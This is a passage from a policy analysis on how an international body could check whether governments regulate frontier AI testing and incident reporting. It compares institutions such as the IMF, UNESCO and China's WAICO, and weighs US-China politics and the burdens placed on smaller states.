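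| World Bank | Only AI that affects development | Nearly all states, but its ratings matter mainly to poor ones | Good at judging public institutions, with few people who can judge a model test | Strong over poor borrowers, none over the United States | Acceptance |
| ITU | Communications technology, including AI in networks | Nearly all states, including both powers | Engineers who write product standards | Embarrassment over a low score | Acceptance |
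| UNESCO | AI ethics, by its members' decision of 2021 | Nearly all states, but without the United States from 2027 | Policy advisers | Publicity only | Grading |
| OECD, through a separate forum | The OECD Council could grant one | Small membership, but its tax forum covers most of the world | The best review method, with borrowed testers | Whatever large markets attach to its ratings | Consent |
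| UN General Assembly | Can make recommendations on any part of the subject | All 193 UN members | An expert panel that may not prescribe policy | Publicity only | Evidence |
| Security Council | Can bind every state if it finds a threat to peace | Binds all states | Small expert staffs for other subjects | Sanctions, except against states with a veto | Acceptance, or publication if the powers agreed |

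Some of these failures would be much easier to fix than others. A few lawyers and model testers could write a decent grading scale in a year, so UNESCO's problem is mostly political. Widening the IMF's mandate would take years and require American consent. Any institution that overcame its first obstacle would still need to obtain test reports on unreleased models, which none of them has done before.

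### Lending assessors to a universal body

The lack of technical competence is the easiest of these gaps to fill by dividing the work. A universal institution could organise missions, keep the files and publish the reports, and AI security institutes could lend it people who understand model tests. The IMF already borrows assessors this way, as it did for Switzerland.

The staffing is manageable if the institution doesn't visit every state. Suppose a team has four members, two who can judge a model test and two who know how regulators work. If each member spends ten weeks preparing, visiting and writing, one mission takes 40 weeks of work. Ten missions a year, one for each state with a frontier developer or very large data centres, would take 400 weeks of work, or about nine full-time people. Visiting all 193 UN members every year would take about 170 people.

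Independence is harder to arrange. An assessor on loan from the British institute will return to it, and may not want to embarrass a government whose companies give the institute access to their models. The universal institution could choose assessors itself from a common pool and pay them during a mission. It might let a state object to one name but not pick the replacement. American and Chinese citizens shouldn't assess each other's countries, since each government would assume that the other's experts were collecting intelligence.

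Most of the experienced testers come from American allies, so China would ask for its own experts in the pool. A mixed team might include one person from Singapore and one from Brazil, with neither the United States nor China choosing both.

The assessors could also read the most sensitive reports on the authority's premises and take away only their answers to a fixed list of questions. They would record whether the testers had tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability, without copying the prompts that succeeded. There is some precedent for letting foreign officials this close to a model. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But Britain and the United States were allies, and the companies had agreed to the tests. A Chinese regulator opening its files to a team led by a Japanese official would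 be a much bigger step.

Another way to divide the work is by subject. The IMF could examine how bank supervisors handle AI, UNESCO or the UN Development Programme could help user states set up an office that receives incident warnings, and a peer-review forum could deal with the states that have frontier developers. Each institution would stay close to its present mandate, which would make acceptance much easier. But nobody would be responsible for the overall assessment. A government with good bank supervision and no power over developers could advertise the first result and ignore the second, much as Uzbekistan's central bank merged its two best grades. At a minimum, the institutions would have to publish their findings in one place and use the same definition of a serious incident.

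Washington and Beijing would find it more tempting to check each other privately and leave everyone else to a universal institution. They would avoid inspectors from third countries, and they might share more with each other than with a large organisation. But no other government would see the results. The countries most exposed to American and Chinese models would have to trust the two powers' word while undergoing public assessments themselves, so they would have little reason to cooperate.

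### The institutes' network

The AI institutes already have an international network. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately.

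Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. Their first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and showed that small differences in method could change the results noticeably. Exercises in 2025 covered tests in several languages and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. People who have done this work know how a test that looks sound on paper can go wrong, and someone assessing a regulator has to notice such problems.

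The network doesn't assess governments and has no authority to send inspectors to them. Nine full-time assessors would be less than one per founding member, but Britain would probably supply many of them, because its institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and several others were far smaller. Those assessors would be away from their institutes just when new models needed testing, so governments that supplied them would want something in return, such as early access to the missions' findings about testing methods.

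China was not among the founding members and presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. A universal institution could recruit from both, but they would first need to agree on what counts as an adequate test. A joint exercise on an open model, which either side can download, would show how far apart they are without requiring either to reveal anything about unreleased systems.

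Kenya may be useful here because it was the only African founding member of the network and has also signed the agreement that set up China's new AI organisation.

### Beijing's own organisation

China's alternative to rules written in the West is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members (Xinhua, 2026).

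SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names 37 of them, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Malaysia. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, also relays a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population, but their populations add up to closer to 40 percent. The list does not include India, the United Arab Emirates, or any member of the G7 or the EU. Anna Sytnik (2026) writes in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Bangladesh chose to be an observer and that Singapore was still considering an invitation.

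A country that has signed the agreement has not yet joined it, however. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and Guo said China was the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business website, says that happened on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

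WAICO's founding text gives it a plausible role in standards. Its functions include coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards, and it deals only with civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Any state may apply to join. Each member has one vote in the Council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could adopt a standard. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce binding rules without a further treaty, which would be hard to ignore in UN discussions.

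So WAICO could manage the first step more easily than most of the older institutions, at least for its own members, but it would have trouble after that. Neither Magliveras nor Sytnik describes any procedure for reviewing a member's laws. Sytnik, who belongs to an expert council on the BRICS group, notes that WAICO has no permanent independent body of technical experts and settles disputes only through consultation. It may also accept money from companies and private individuals if the Council approves, with no limit on any one donor's share. If WAICO ever assessed governments, a developer could become a major donor to the body judging its regulator.

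WAICO's early work has focused on access to AI. Guo told reporters that China would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Such help could give WAICO some leverage, because a government that depended on cheap Chinese models might adopt a Chinese testing standard to keep them, without anyone assessing its compliance. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

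### What the two governments would accept

China's stated principles would make grading its compliance awkward. In October Guo said that his government supported every country's digital sovereignty and right to an AI path suited to its own conditions, according to the Serbian report *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*, published by Kurir. In July Xi Jinping called for "just and equitable" global governance and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, which The Business Times interprets as criticism of American policy. These positions don't rule out a common standard, but they suggest that Beijing would want some room to choose how to apply one.

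The United States prefers to deal with China directly. In 2026 it agreed to an incident channel with China, voted against the UN's scientific panel and continued its withdrawal from UNESCO. It may also be trying to keep other countries out of Chinese institutions. Sytnik writes that American officials drafted a warning to members of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on the supply chains behind AI, that they could lose their place if they also joined the Chinese system. Kazakhstan has joined both. The warning was only a draft, and Sytnik is not a neutral observer of American policy, but the threat would be serious for states that need American chips.

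A universal institution would have to stay out of this contest. If it checked a standard that either power had written alone, some states would see an assessment as taking sides. If both powers had signed the standard, Kazakhstan or Malaysia could accept an assessment without offending either. Smaller countries therefore have a practical reason to want a joint text, even if they had no part in writing it.

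### Rules for countries that had no say

Countries that had no part in writing the standards would object to being left out, and they have a strong case. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). If only two powers wrote the standards, many more countries would be excluded.

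A club of AI powers could consult non-members before finishing its standards, as the Basel Committee did. WAICO might help, since its members could agree on joint comments and would be harder to ignore as a group. Consultation would slow the drafting, but if testing methods stayed in a separate document, it would only have to cover governments' duties.

The objection is also stronger against some parts of the requirement than others. When the United States and China agree to let others check their testing laws, they place a burden on themselves, and Senegal loses nothing by having had no part in the drafting. But Senegal's government should have a say in any requirement that it pay for an office and meet a reporting deadline. A fair text would therefore immediately bind the states that drafted it and leave the duties of user states open until those states had negotiated them.

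### Authors who escape their own standard

Outsiders would also fear that the powers that wrote the standards might exempt themselves, much as the United States stayed out of the automatic exchange of tax data. Banking is a more encouraging precedent, since the IMF published detailed grades against the Basel principles for the United States in 2015 and for China in 2017, although neither country had to accept them.

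But both countries had large banks that wanted foreign investors and regulators to trust them, and the grades were for supervisors whose basic methods were not secret. An American AI regulator, if one existed, would hold files that the government considered sensitive for national security.

The best safeguard is probably for the institution to assess the two powers that wrote the standards, and publish both results on the same day, before assessing anyone else. If either power withdrew, the other countries would have no obligations. This would work only as far as the two powers cared whether other countries complied. They probably care about the Emirates and Malaysia, where companies can rent large data centres. They may care much less whether a small island has an incident office, and would lose little if it refused to set one up.

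### Checking countries that build nothing

The last objection is that universal checks would waste money, and this is largely true of checks on testing. Mills reports that, according to Gill, the UN's technology envoy, researchers and developers across Africa's 54 countries have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Most African authorities could have a perfect testing law and never use it, so inspectors would be more useful in California or Beijing.

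Incident warnings are different because a flawed model can do harm wherever people use it. Checking compliance with this part takes little more than a short annual form and an unannounced call to the emergency number. A trained official and some equipment would help a country that failed the check more than a bad grade would.

The tax forum had to review tiny jurisdictions because money can move to a new haven within hours. Frontier training can't relocate that quickly while it needs a very large data centre, which takes many months to plan and build. An institution could therefore wait until a country approved such a data centre before scheduling its first full mission there.
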